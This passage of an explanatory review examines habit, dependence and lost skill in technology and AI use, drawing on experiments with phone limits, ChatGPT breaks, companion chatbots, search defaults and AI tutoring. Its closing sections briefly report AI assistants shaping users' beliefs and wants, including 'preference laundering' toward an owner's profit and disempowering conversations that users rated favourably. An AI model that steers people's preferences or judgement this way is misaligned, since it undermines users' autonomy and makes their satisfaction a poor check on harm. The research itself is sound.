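With the paper's estimates, λρ/(1 − ρ) is about 0.49, so a lasting change in b eventually changes use by about 1/(1 − 0.49) ≈ 1.96 times as much. In their first three weeks, before the habit stock had time to adjust, the time limits cut use by 24.3 minutes a day. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 48 minutes, or 31% of the original 153, which is how the paper reaches its headline result that self-control problems cause 31% of use. The 48 minutes is the model's projection of the eventual average reduction, which the experiment did not observe.

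### How far to trust the projection

If the model were right, the effect of the limits should have grown as the habit stock ran down. From an initial reduction of 24 minutes, the formulas predict reductions of about 33, 38 and 41 minutes in the next three periods. Instead, the effect shrank to 19 minutes in the final week. Allcott and colleagues note this tension and suggest that habits may respond differently to limits than to prices, or that people gradually lost the motivation to restrict themselves.

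The mismatch matters because the payment data cannot test the model. The researchers calculate ρ and λ from the three payment effects, so the model will reproduce those effects whether or not it is right. The limits provide a separate check, and their trend is the opposite of what the model predicts.

The estimate of ρ is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 0.49. If λρ stays at 0.34, the two ends of that interval give long-run reductions of about 40 and 76 minutes.

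The calculation assumes that use rises in proportion to the stock, that the stock fades by the same fraction in every period, and that everyone has the same ρ and λ. It also assumes that people ignore the future effects of what they do now, which is close to what the experiment found. Another assumption is that the limits remove all temptation and do nothing else; if they remove only part of it, the true effect of temptation is larger. Participants' use is assumed to have been steady at the start, although the pandemic had just begun and 88% said it had increased their phone use. The calculation also leaves out the effect of one person's use on another's.

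The model also does not identify what the stock consists of. Allcott and colleagues mention cues and automaticity, but also learning that people later forget and online friendships that weaken without attention. Removing habit formation from the model would cut use by 75 minutes a day, but some of that time could reflect skills and contacts that people are glad to have.

In a policy brief also titled *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) add that the experiment included no one under 18 and that short-video feeds have spread widely since. The average also covers large differences between participants. In their model, self-control problems account for more than 100 minutes a day for 13% of participants and less than 10 minutes for 22%.

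### Two weeks without ChatGPT

Between May and July 2026, Zhao, Wang and colleagues studied 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day (*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, 2026). They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to give them up for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device.

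Two weeks after the break, 442 participants answered a follow-up survey. Those who had stopped for 14 days reported spending 0.43 standard deviations less time on AI than the one-day group. On its own, this would suggest that the break had weakened a habit.

The usage records don't clearly support that conclusion. Among the 326 people who shared them, the groups did not differ significantly in messages, chat sessions or time spent. The two-week group averaged 68 fewer minutes on ChatGPT in the two weeks after the break than in the two weeks before it, but this change was not significantly different from the control group's.

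The records are too imprecise to rule out an effect on time. The paper's estimate of −0.11 and p-value of 0.80 imply a 95% confidence interval from about −1.0 to 0.8, which includes both a large fall and a large rise. The number of sessions is more informative, with an estimate of −0.04 and an implied interval from about −0.2 to 0.15. It also comes closer to measuring a habit of opening the assistant, and should have shown a large drop in how often people opened ChatGPT if the break had caused one.

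Zhao and colleagues describe the result as a lasting shift in how people perceive their AI use. That description is fair, because people who have just earned $80 for avoiding AI have reason to see themselves as lighter users. They may also have cut back on other assistants, which would not appear in the ChatGPT records.

The trial had clearer results for people's social lives. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the control group, and the gap was 0.16 at follow-up. The two-week group also met more people in person and felt better supported. Their mood, general well-being and working hours did not change significantly.

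Some participants said that during the break they asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues when they would normally have asked an assistant. If they had been turning to AI without thinking, the break may have interrupted that habit and brought back an older one of asking people. But only 7.7% of the two-week group's written answers about their social lives mentioned turning to people instead of AI, while 42% described little or no change. Participants also knew which group they were in and rated their own loneliness.

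Loneliness fell more among people who had held ChatGPT accounts for longer, but it did not fall more among heavier daily users. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI may become more embedded in routines over the years. However, the researchers could not assign account age at random, so long-standing users could differ from newer ones in many other ways.

The paper gives only one total for the two weeks after the break, so it does not show how quickly people returned to ChatGPT. Someone who resumed their old routines immediately could have the same total as someone who started slowly and then caught up. The habit-stock model cannot be used either, because it needs two periods after the break to separate ρ from λ. The researchers also did not ask how automatic people's use felt, so they could not tell a weakened habit from a deliberate decision to use AI less.

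### Starting a routine instead of stopping one

Researchers can also assign people to use a product every day, then stop requiring it and see who continues. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, had 183 people spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. They paid participants, with bonuses for doing the task on most days, and checked time-stamped screenshots.

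Four weeks after the study ended, 65 people from each group answered a follow-up survey.

| | Replika | Word games |
|---|---|---|
| Carried on after the study | 14 of 65 (22%) | 40 of 65 (62%) |
| Still going at the follow-up | 6 of 65 (9%) | 26 of 65 (40%) |

Guingrich and Graziano predicted that the chatbot would be no more habit-forming than the games, and participants continued with it considerably less than with the games. This is useful evidence against the idea that a companion chatbot will hook most people who try it. The comparison is less informative about habit itself. The games were already popular, so some people may have been returning to an old routine, and each game offers a new puzzle every day, which gives players a reason to come back. Participants reported only whether they had continued and for how long, not how often they played or chatted or whether they did so automatically.

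The trial also lasted only three weeks, so it could not detect a habit that needs two months to form. Lally and colleagues found a median of 66 days for everyday habits. The trial assigned Replika to people who might never have chosen it, so it could not show what happens to people who seek out a companion chatbot, like the women Depounti and Natale interviewed.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) also varied the chatbot's behaviour in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted a language model's internal signals to make it warmer or colder, and had 2,028 British adults talk to one version every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 had a single conversation. At first, people found the warm versions more engaging than the cold ones by 11 points out of 100, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Sadness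 at the end of conversations grew over the weeks, and did so faster with the warm versions.

Kirk and colleagues measured a growing wish to continue. This resembles a habit that persists after its reward has faded, but a habit can start an action without any such wish. The sadness also rose mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. The study required conversations every weekday, so attendance could not show who would have come back unprompted.

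Using a chatbot can make people more likely to use it again long before a habit has formed. In one of three studies in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), people first did two short tasks, either with a chatbot or alone. They then chose whether to use the chatbot for two easy tasks, such as adding 27 and 56. Those who had begun with the chatbot used it for 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had begun alone.

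Two repetitions are far too few to build a habit. People who had used the chatbot were less likely to think that working alone was faster, although across the later tasks those who chose AI took about seven seconds longer. A changed belief could therefore explain at least part of the difference. Yu and colleagues measured the difference only within one session, so they could not tell whether it would last until the next day. Longer experiments also need careful interpretation, because beliefs as well as habits can lead people to keep using AI from one period to the next.

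### Choosing the length of the break

A break has to last long enough to weaken a habit. In the habit-stock model, someone who stops completely adds nothing to the stock, so it fades. If the stock behind AI use faded as quickly as the one Allcott and colleagues estimated for phone apps, the amounts left would be roughly as follows.

| Length of complete break | Habit stock remaining |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 94% |
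| 4 days | 79% |
| 14 days | 45% |
| 21 days | 30% |

These figures are only a guide because they use a rate from different products. They suggest that Zhao and colleagues chose a sensible control condition, since one day without AI should barely affect a habit but means that both groups experience stopping. They also suggest that a break of a few days mainly shows how people cope without AI.

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied such a break. Ten frequent users in South Korea gave up language models for four working days and kept a diary of the moments when they wanted to use one. They turned to search engines, asked other people, accepted lower standards in their writing, or put tasks off. One participant said after the study that she should now start on the tasks she had put off.

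If people save up tasks and give them all to the assistant when it returns, their use will jump, and the jump could be mistaken for a strong habit. Researchers can reduce this risk by following people for several weeks and asking what they used the assistant for in the first few days after its return. Oh and colleagues had no control group and did not measure use after the break, so they could not test for habit. Their diaries also can't be used to measure how often people felt the urge to use the assistant, because they asked for at least five entries a day and received 200 in total, exactly the minimum for ten people over four days.

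A longer break weakens the stock further, but it also gives people time to learn other tools, change jobs or leave the study.

*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) reports a follow-up of 114 people a year after a trial in which some had used AI daily for five weeks to discuss personal matters. Neither that group nor the comparison group had reported a measurable rise in dependence during the trial. A year later, people's earlier motives for using AI predicted which of them had trouble controlling their use. This compares people with different motives, which nobody assigned, so it can't show whether the five weeks created a habit.

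### Comparison groups, records and substitutes

Without a comparison group, researchers could mistake the effect of a holiday or a new version of the product for the effect of a break. Even with a good comparison group, the groups can become unbalanced if people drop out. In the ChatGPT trial, 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey of the intervention period, compared with 74% of the control group, perhaps because the control group's bonus was only $5.71. If the controls who left were the least interested in changing their AI use, those who stayed would be unusually keen to cut back, which would make the break look less effective than it was. Zhao and colleagues reweighted their main results to allow for drop-out and got similar results, but only about half of the original 625 people shared the usage records that matter most for habit.

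Allcott and colleagues lost only 5.6% of participants after telling them about their treatment. They gave two surveys first, so that less committed people would drop out early, and held back most of the payment until the end. Just before revealing the treatments, they warned people that dropping out later could seriously harm the research, and invited them to leave then or commit to finishing.

Usage records are especially important in these experiments because the treatment can change how people describe their behaviour. Self-reports about AI use are unreliable even without a treatment. Only 12 of the 52 people who gave Cheng and colleagues their chat histories had correctly named their most frequent kind of use. In another study by Yu and colleagues, people used a chatbot on 47% of simple tasks, while a separate group predicted they would use one on 33%. Records have gaps too, so the best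 design collects both records and self-reports, and adds the four automaticity statements before and after the break.

Researchers also need to know what people use instead. In the phone experiment, participants spent about half of the time they saved through the limits on other apps. Someone who can't use ChatGPT may ask Gemini, or read the AI summary above a page of search results. Their ChatGPT record would then show a break, even though their habit of asking an AI had continued. The extension in the ChatGPT trial blocked websites in one browser. It could detect ChatGPT messages from a phone, but the researchers relied on people to report any use of other assistants' phone apps. According to the records, 81% of those in the two-week group who finished the trial complied fully, but the real figure may be lower because some use of other assistants may have gone unreported.

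Finally, researchers have to decide what to interrupt. Removing the whole assistant takes away its prompts, its answers and everything it does for the user, so any of these losses could explain a change in behaviour. *Supporting Habit Formation in Pre-Meal Photo Capture* (2026) used a narrower design. Participants had an app for photographing their food before meals, with features meant to encourage the habit. The researchers withdrew those features after 14 days and restored them a week later, keeping the camera working throughout. If people keep taking photographs during the week without encouragement, the behaviour no longer depends on it, though they might be continuing by choice rather than habit.

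A grocery service could use the same design to test the two kinds of habit separately. For three weeks, it could stop sending the Sunday message to a random half of households and change nothing else in the app. If parents there still open the app at six, they no longer need the message to prompt them. In another random group, it could keep the message but replace the list of old orders with an empty cart. If these families still order the children's usual cereal every week, they don't depend on the assistant to suggest it.

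## Finding out why people keep doing it

After an AI assistant stops suggesting a cereal, a family may keep ordering it out of habit, because the children like it, or because the parent doesn't know that a better one costs less. The reason matters because a remedy for one cause can be useless for another. If the parent has forgotten that the order repeats, a reminder could be enough to end it. The same reminder would do little for a parent who dislikes the service but dreads entering everyone's allergies into a new one, and it would annoy a family that is happy with its breakfast.

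### Eight causes and how to test for them

The table lists eight reasons people may continue with a product or behaviour after an interruption. Most of the tests work only if researchers decide at random who gets the treatment.

| Cause | Test | Expected result if this is the cause | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Let people try the alternatives, then ask them to choose again and help anyone who wants to switch | They choose the same product | Nothing needs fixing |
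| Learning that the product is good | Pay some people to use it for a while, then ask everyone to choose | Those who used it rate it more highly and choose it more often | Nothing, if what they learned is true |
| Inattention | Ask some people which option they want and leave the rest alone | More of those who have to choose switch | Reminders and end dates |
| Switching cost | Remind everyone that they can leave, and move data and settings for some of them | Those who get the help switch, while those who get only a reminder stay | Easy transfer of data |
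| Mistaken belief about alternatives | Have some people try an alternative | They rate it more highly than before, and some adopt it | Trials and accurate information |
| Habit | Change the usual cue, but not the product or its price | Use falls, or people start the old action without meaning to | Changing cues |
| Weak self-control or addiction | Offer limits that people can set in advance, and ask about control and harm | People restrict themselves. With addiction, they also continue despite serious harm | Limits, or treatment for addiction |
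| Lost skill | Take the assistant away and compare people's work with that of people who never had it | They do worse or give up sooner, and go back to the assistant for those tasks | Practice without the assistant |

Several causes can affect the same person, and one can keep another going. For example, habit may have kept some of the London commuters from looking for a faster route, and so preserved a mistaken belief. A single test will therefore rarely explain everything, and it helps to give several groups different treatments at the same time.

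### An experiment with search engines

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues used this approach in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026) to study why about 90% of web searches go to Google. Two of the researchers had also run the phone experiment that paid people to use apps less. For the search study, 2,354 Americans with desktop or laptop computers installed a browser extension in spring 2024. It recorded which search engine they used until two months after the first survey. The main results cover the 1,461 people who searched regularly, had a consistent search engine and kept the extension to the end. At the start, 96% of this group used Google.

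The researchers randomly assigned the Google users to four groups.

| Group | What the researchers did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Showed people how to change their bookmarks | They made about 1% of their later searches on Bing |
| Active choice | Asked people which search engine they wanted as their default, and showed them how to set it | 1.2% switched to Bing |
| Default change | Offered $10 to make Bing the default for two days, then left people alone | 81% accepted, and 46% of those were still on Bing two months later |
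| Paid trial | Offered a payment to use Bing for two weeks, then asked people to choose again | For $10, 58% switched, and 33% of those stayed with Bing |

Requiring Google users to choose between Google and Bing barely changed what they used, which means few of them were using Google only because they had never changed a setting. People who had used Bing for two weeks were far more likely to pick it than the active choice group, though both groups had the same two options and the same help. They also rated Bing's overall quality higher than before, closing about a third of the original gap with Google.

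Members of the default change group did not have to choose again, and they gradually switched back to Google. Of those who accepted the $10, 66% were using Bing after one week and 60% after two. At the end, the researchers asked some of those still using Bing why they had stayed. About 42% said they had forgotten to change back or found it too much effort, and 38% said they preferred Bing.

The 32 participants who began with Bing reacted differently to an active choice, and 14% of them moved to Google. Most of the 32 used Microsoft's Edge browser, which defaults to Bing, so some had probably preferred Google all along. The percentage is imprecise because the group was so small.

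### How much each cause contributed

Allcott and colleagues fitted a model to these results. Before the experiment, the share of people who have left their browser's default search engine for the other one is

share = (1 − φ) · S(q − c)

Here φ is the share of people who never reconsider their choice, q is how much better people believe the other search engine is (negative if they think it is worse), and c is the cost of switching, spread over time. S(q − c) is the share of attentive people who would switch, given that tastes vary.

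Comparing the groups helps separate the causes. The paid trial group and the active choice group both had to choose a search engine, but only the first had used Bing, so the difference between them measures the effect of experience. The default change group had also used Bing but did not have to choose again. After four weeks, it made about 40% of its searches on Bing, compared with 22% in the paid trial group. In the model, inattention accounts for much of that gap.

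The estimated switching cost was a negligible 0.4 cents per two weeks. The model classifies 34% of people as persistently inattentive (95% confidence interval: 20% to 41%). Everyone else has an 82% chance of reconsidering in any two-week period, so about 97% of them would reconsider within four weeks.

Experience with Bing had a small effect on how much people valued it but a large effect on whether they used it. Before trying Bing, the median Chrome user would have needed to be paid $3.20 to use it for two weeks, and afterwards $2.99. This 21-cent drop was enough to change behavior because many people only slightly preferred Google. An offer of $1 moved 31% of searches to Bing, while $25 moved only 74%, so a sizeable minority strongly preferred Google.

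Inattention changes what people do only if they would otherwise switch, so a third of people can be inattentive even though an active choice moved only 1.2% of Google users. In the active choice group, about 2.6% of Chrome users ended up with Bing, including a few who already used it. If a third of those people had been inattentive, Bing would have lost less than one percentage point. After the $10 offer moved people to Bing, many had a reason to go back, but some never did. Researchers who look for inattention only among contented users will miss most of it. In the grocery example, the time to test for it is after the child has stopped liking yoghurt.

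The 34% is less certain than the switching results. More people accepted the default change group's two days on Bing than the paid trial group's two weeks. Among only those who accepted, Bing's share at the end was 46% in the default change group and about 35% in the paid trial group, a smaller gap. But people willing to spend two weeks on Bing probably already liked it more, which would make inattention look less important than it was. The study also lasted only two months, so some of the "permanently inattentive" might have changed back later.

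### Why continued use can look like habit

Usage records alone can't show whether two days created a habit in the default change group. People were still searching on Bing every day two months later, on the same computers and without being paid. But two days is far too short for most habits to form, and 42% of the stayers in the survey gave forgetting or effort as their reason.

Many of these people probably had an older habit of typing questions into the browser's address bar. They kept that habit throughout the experiment, and a browser setting determined which company received the search. Similarly, if a phone maker changes which assistant opens when people hold down a button, millions of people could start using the new one every day without forming a new habit. Helping them break a habit would be pointless if they only needed to be asked which assistant they wanted.

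The people who stayed with Bing after a paid trial are harder to classify. When the researchers asked them why they stayed, 66% said Bing was better than they expected, which suggests learning, and 57% said they had got used to it, which sounds more like habit. Respondents could give both reasons.

Allcott and colleagues tested whether the distinction between learning and habit mattered by rerunning their model with habit in place of learning. In one version, using an unfamiliar search engine has a drawback that disappears permanently after the first trial. In the other, people who get used to one search engine lose their familiarity with the other. Both versions gave nearly the same predictions about which search engine people would use, so the experiment cannot separate learning from habit. Habit in this model also differs from habit in psychology because it makes a product more pleasant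 or easier to use without requiring a cue.

The ratings suggest that familiarity played some part. People rated Bing more highly on nearly everything, including privacy, although two weeks of searching shows little about how a company treats personal data. They also didn't click on Bing's results more often as the trial went on. A longer experiment could switch people back to Google for a month before asking them to choose again. Most would still remember that Bing was better than they had expected, but any familiarity with it would have started to fade.

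One part of the experiment resembled the test with stale popcorn. The researchers offered some Google users $10 to use Bing for two weeks, and for half of them the extension secretly reversed the order of results on each page, putting the best ones at the bottom. This half clicked on the top result much less often and rated Bing lower than the other half did. Even so, Bing's share of their searches was only 3.4 percentage points lower. That difference was not statistically significant, although the true effect could be as large as 9 points. Neal and colleagues' popcorn eaters also continued with something worse, but they had long-standing habits. The Bing users had only two weeks' practice and had just made a deliberate choice, so it is more likely that they didn't care much about the order of the results than that they were acting out of habit.

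The finding of negligible switching costs may not apply to AI assistants, which may hold months of information about the user. Changing a search engine takes a few clicks and loses very little. The participants were also paid survey takers, so they may have been unusually willing to switch for a dollar. The study's method would apply to assistants better than its percentages would. A company could randomly assign users to three groups, then ask the first which assistant they want, pay the second to try a competitor, and help the third move their stored preferences.

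### Habit and addiction

A strong habit is different from an addiction, though people often call it one. According to Scimex's *You're probably less addicted to Instagram than you think*, the usual signs of addiction are difficulty controlling use, cravings, withdrawal symptoms, and continuing despite harm. A habit requires none of these. For example, someone who opens Instagram at every bus stop may not miss it on a day when they walk.

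In a 2025 paper, Ian Anderson and the habit researcher Wendy Wood studied how often people confuse habit with addiction. They surveyed 1,204 American adults who used Instagram. About 18% at least partly agreed that they were addicted, but only about 2% had symptoms consistent with possible addiction, according to Particle News' *USC study finds many adults overstate Instagram addiction*. More frequent users had stronger habits, but frequency alone did not determine who was at risk of addiction, Ahene reports in *Most Instagram users overestimate their addiction to social media, study finds*.

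Anderson and Wood think news coverage contributes to the confusion. They found that 4,383 American articles from a three-year period used the phrase "social media addiction" and 50 used "social media habit". A count of articles can't show what readers came to believe. Still, the researchers worry that people who think they are addicted may feel less able to control their use, and may rely on willpower when it would be easier to turn off notifications, remove other cues or find something else to do when they would usually use social media.

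The 2% figure comes from people's answers to a survey, and clinicians might have reached a different one. Two percent would still be about 2.4 million American Instagram users. The result also covers only one social media app, where people mostly look at posts, and an assistant that holds conversations could affect people differently.

Research on chatbots is less advanced. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues, who compared strict definitions of concepts such as attachment and addiction with what 12 studies of robots and chatbots had measured. Psychological attachment involves wanting to stay close to someone, turning to them in distress, gaining the confidence to explore from them, and feeling distress at separation. Relying on a chatbot for reassurance does not meet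 that definition. It isn't an addiction either, unless the person loses control or continues despite real harm.

Impram and Szabo's team concluded that the studies had not shown either attachment or a distinct addiction. Some people may still be addicted to chatbots, since a study that never measured loss of control could not have detected it. The team also lost the records of its original search and had to reconstruct the list of studies, which it does not present as complete.

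Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, argue instead that addiction is a useful framework for intensive chatbot use, particularly among people vulnerable to psychosis. They draw on early clinical observations of people who became seriously unwell. The two positions are compatible if addiction is rare, because clinicians mostly see people who are already in difficulty, and surveys of ordinary users include few of them.

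### What studies mean by problematic AI use

Many researchers avoid the word "addiction" and write about "problematic use" or "dependence" instead, but they use these terms inconsistently. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies and found that the terms mainly referred to three things: compulsive use, overreliance on AI for thinking, and emotional dependence. Some studies treated dependence and addiction as synonyms, while others distinguished them. One used "problematic use" to mean plagiarism and cheating.

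A student who can't write an essay without ChatGPT and a lonely person who can't stop talking to it could both score highly on a dependence questionnaire. The student might need practice at writing, but that wouldn't help the lonely person. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that some questionnaires may not distinguish emotional dependence from relying on AI as a tool. Most of the 37 studies it reviewed surveyed people only once, and 20 used college or university students, so they are little help in working out whether the chatbot use or the problems came first, or how common the problems are among other people.

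Suh and colleagues' one-year follow-up has an advantage, which is that they measured people's motives well before they measured problematic AI use. They define this as use that someone struggles to control and that interferes with the rest of their life. Their 114 participants rated ten statements about it from 1 to 5. The average was 1.62, and only seven people scored above the midpoint. Five weeks of discussing personal matters with AI had made no detectable difference to this score a year later, although the trial's groups were too small to rule out a modest effect.

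Problematic use correlated more strongly with using AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties (0.69) than with using it often (0.44). Even among people who had originally wanted AI for practical purposes, emotional use accounted for most of the link between that motivation and later problems. This supports Anderson and Wood's point that frequent use is a poor sign of addiction. Ana, who opened her assistant nearly every morning in the earlier example, could score close to 1.

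The correlation of 0.69 probably exaggerates the difference. The original questionnaire covers using ChatGPT to relieve helplessness or anxiety, which is close to using it to manage feelings, so the researchers may have partly measured the same thing twice. They also measured emotional use and problematic use at the same time, so either could have led to the other.

Suh and colleagues left out two of the original statements because another questionnaire in the same survey covered similar topics. One was about feeling anxious and irritable without access, and the other was about trying unsuccessfully to cut down. These statements are among the best ways to tell addiction from an ordinary habit, so the score is less useful for that purpose without them. People who dropped out before the follow-up had been more impulsive and more likely to report a mental health condition than those who stayed,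 so the follow-up may have missed some of those most at risk. Older participants reported more problematic use, whereas the studies of compulsive use that Dagnino and colleagues reviewed tended to find more of it among younger people.

### When heavy users cut back

Some people who feel addicted to chatbots manage to use them less. PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction* describes what users said about trying to cut back. Deleting the apps had mixed results, and many people found willpower was not enough. Those who used chatbots for escapist role-play did better when they took up drawing or writing fan fiction. These hobbies offer a similar kind of story, so their success may mean people wanted the stories more than the chatbot.

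Such accounts show that people can stop, but not how many succeed or for how long. Reports of cutting back also need to be checked against usage records. In the trial that paid people to give up AI for two weeks, participants later reported spending less time on it, but their ChatGPT records showed no clear drop in use.

Even a confirmed fall in use can have several explanations. A student may use ChatGPT less because term has ended, or because a new timetable has removed the cue for a habit. Someone recovering from an addiction may show the same fall after months of effort. Failed attempts to cut back are more informative. If a person repeatedly decides to stop, cannot, and suffers for it, satisfaction and forgetfulness are poor explanations for the continued use. Researchers should therefore ask heavy users whether they have tried to cut back, what happened, and what difficulties the attempt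 caused, then compare their answers with the logs.

### Losing the ability to do without

People may also keep using an assistant because they have become worse at working without it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested for this effect in three experiments with American adults, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. "Persistence" in the title means continuing to work on a difficult problem, not the persistence of a habit.

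In the first experiment, participants worked through 12 fraction problems. Half could ask GPT-5 for help in a sidebar. It already had each problem and its solution, so they could get the result by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers. The second experiment repeated this with a better design, and the third used reading comprehension.

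| Experiment | People analysed | Solved without AI, after using it | Solved by those who never had it | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped by those who never had it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, better design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% (difference not significant) |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first result is probably too large. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the assistant could pass that test without knowing any arithmetic. This rule removed 43 people from the comparison group and only 6 from the AI group, which left the comparison group stronger at math. In the second experiment, everyone took a short test before the assistant appeared, and the researchers used those scores to decide whom to exclude. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage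 points to 6, and the smaller figure is the more trustworthy estimate for fractions.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter. In the second experiment, the 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems and skipped 13%. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76% and skipped 5%, much like people who never had the assistant. The groups had done about equally well on the first test, but people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for answers may have cared less about the task from the start.

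The AI group may have missed a chance to improve rather than lost a skill they already had. The comparison group had just practised on a dozen problems by themselves, while many people in the AI group had not. The practical consequence is similar if someone uses an assistant for years while others practise, but a person who never learned something will need different help from one who is out of practice.

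The higher skip rate could also have more than one explanation. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so working alone feels harder than before. But participants didn't lose money by skipping, and some may just have been annoyed at losing the assistant. Each session lasted about 15 minutes and the test came immediately afterwards, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts until the next day or grows with months of use.

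If the effect lasts, it could keep people using an assistant even if they had no habit of doing so. Someone who asks for an answer today would find the work slightly harder tomorrow, and so have more reason to ask again. This would look like habit formation in usage records, because past use would be increasing present use. But changing the cue would not help much, since the person would still find the work harder.

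Liu and colleagues did not let participants use the assistant again, so they could not see whether the people who did worse also returned to it more. In an experiment by Yu and colleagues, people who had just used a chatbot chose it more often for later tasks, but those tasks were too easy for lost skill to be a likely reason. A further experiment could give half of an assistant's regular users several weeks of practice without it, then let everyone use it again. If the practice made people better at fractions and they asked for help less often, lack of skill had been a reason they kept using the assistant. If they could now solve the problems easily but still asked it for 5/6 minus 1/3, the researchers would have to look for another cause.

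## Judging whether an entrenched habit is harmful

An entrenched habit can be good, so a reviewer needs further grounds before calling one harmful. Someone who walks to work while their car is being repaired may keep walking after they get it back. The habit is entrenched because it has outlasted its original reason, but it may also be one of their best habits. Habits save effort, and an assistant that strengthens a good one helps its user.

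### Five questions to ask

1. Does the user know that the assistant influences the habit?
2. Would the user endorse the habit on reflection?
3. Can the user undo it cheaply?
4. Whose interest does it serve?
5. What does it displace?

Knowing about an influence matters because people can't object to one they don't know about. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) cites the philosopher Ben Colburn, who argues that changing people's preferences without their awareness interferes with their autonomy, because they can't understand why they want what they want. On this view, learning and deliberate work on one's own character are acceptable, while manipulation and induced addiction are not. A parent knows enough if they can explain that they shop on Sunday evenings because the app messages them then. Users don't have to notice every cue, since nearly all habits would fail that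 standard.

However, knowing about an influence may not be enough to resist it. In the experiment reported in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people made decisions with help from an AI. Those whose AI took their personal context into account felt more influenced than the others, but noticing the influence did not appear to protect them. They also rated the AI no better or worse. A company therefore can't conclude from steady ratings that its assistant isn't changing people's behaviour, and telling users about an influence doesn't settle whether it is acceptable.

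Reflective endorsement is a person's approval of a habit when they are informed about it and think it over. The idea owes much to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. *The Intercepted Self* (Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, 2025) applies his example of two addicts to AI assistants. Both addicts act on the same craving, but the willing addict approves of it, while the unwilling addict wants to be free of it and so does not fully own the action. Philosophers call the craving a first-order desire and the attitude towards it a second-order desire. According to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), the economist David George used second-order preferences to build a theory of welfare for people whose tastes change.

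A reviewer who asks whether people endorse a habit has to ask about both the specific habit and how it formed. *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a set of interviews by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, found that the same person often felt both hope and alarm. An Israeli lawyer saved time by having AI review contracts but feared losing the ability to read them alone. If asked about AI in general, the lawyer could truthfully express either approval or concern. Someone may also be glad to exercise every day but resent the guilt-inducing messages that got them started.

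Undoing a habit can take time and money, and the person may have to relearn skills they lost by relying on the assistant. If a habit is easy to undo, misjudging whether it is harmful does less damage. But a habit that takes seconds to stop can still continue for years if nobody thinks about it.

Companies and users often benefit from the same habit, so profit alone is a poor sign of harm. A system is more worrying if it gradually shifts what people want towards whatever earns its owner money, while appearing to serve their wishes. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls this "preference laundering".

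Displacement is the easiest harm to miss, because the user doesn't see what would have happened without the assistant. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, participants became less lonely during two weeks without AI assistants, although 84.4% of them had used AI mostly for productivity.

### The argument from changed preferences

The obvious way to settle all this would be to ask users whether they are satisfied. One argument against relying on that runs as follows:

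1. The assistant changes what the user does.
2. Repeated behaviour changes what the user wants.
3. People judge their satisfaction by what they want at the time.
4. So later satisfaction may itself be a result of the influence, and cannot by itself justify it.

The argument resembles an older one about adaptive preferences, which are wants that shrink to fit what a person can have. The philosopher Jon Elster illustrated these with the fable of the fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox is content without the grapes, but its contentment is no evidence that it is better off. People who use an assistant may likewise stop wanting whatever it never offers, even though they can usually get it elsewhere.

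Good evidence supports the first premise over short periods. People accept suggestions, and moving a search result down the page makes them click it less. Whether the change lasts depends on the product and the person, as the earlier experiments found.

The second premise, that habits change what people want, is true only sometimes. Schiller and colleagues cite research showing that behaviour shapes preferences as well as expressing them. But the habitual popcorn eaters in the cinema disliked the stale popcorn they were eating, so a habit does not always change a person's tastes to match it. The effect can also be small, as it was for the people who tried Bing in the search experiment. Anyone who relies on the argument should show that the particular habit in dispute has changed what people want.

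These exceptions make complaints about a habit more informative than satisfaction with it. People can notice and say that a habit serves them badly if it has not changed what they want, but those whose wants it has changed may report being satisfied whether or not it has done them any good.

The third premise is too simple, because people also judge themselves by standards that do not change with passing tastes. A dieter can enjoy a cake and disapprove of eating it. Whether people approve of a habit on reflection is therefore better evidence than whether it satisfies them. But repeated influence can change their standards too, and asking whether they approve of those standards raises the same problem, since influence can also shape that approval. A reviewer therefore has to look at how the change happened. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) takes this approach to changes in moral preferences,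 and suggests that AI systems should follow a change that comes from deliberation but may have reason to ignore others.

Users' approval may not show whether a habit is harmful. Anthropic examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for cases where the AI might shape someone's beliefs, values or actions so extensively that it fundamentally compromised their judgement. It found severe potential for this in roughly one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 conversations, depending on the subject. Users tended to rate potentially disempowering exchanges favourably, though The Decoder specifies that these were their initial ratings. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns of a similar problem with measures of wellbeing, since it may become hard to tell whether an assistant has improved a user's life or the user has adapted to the assistant.

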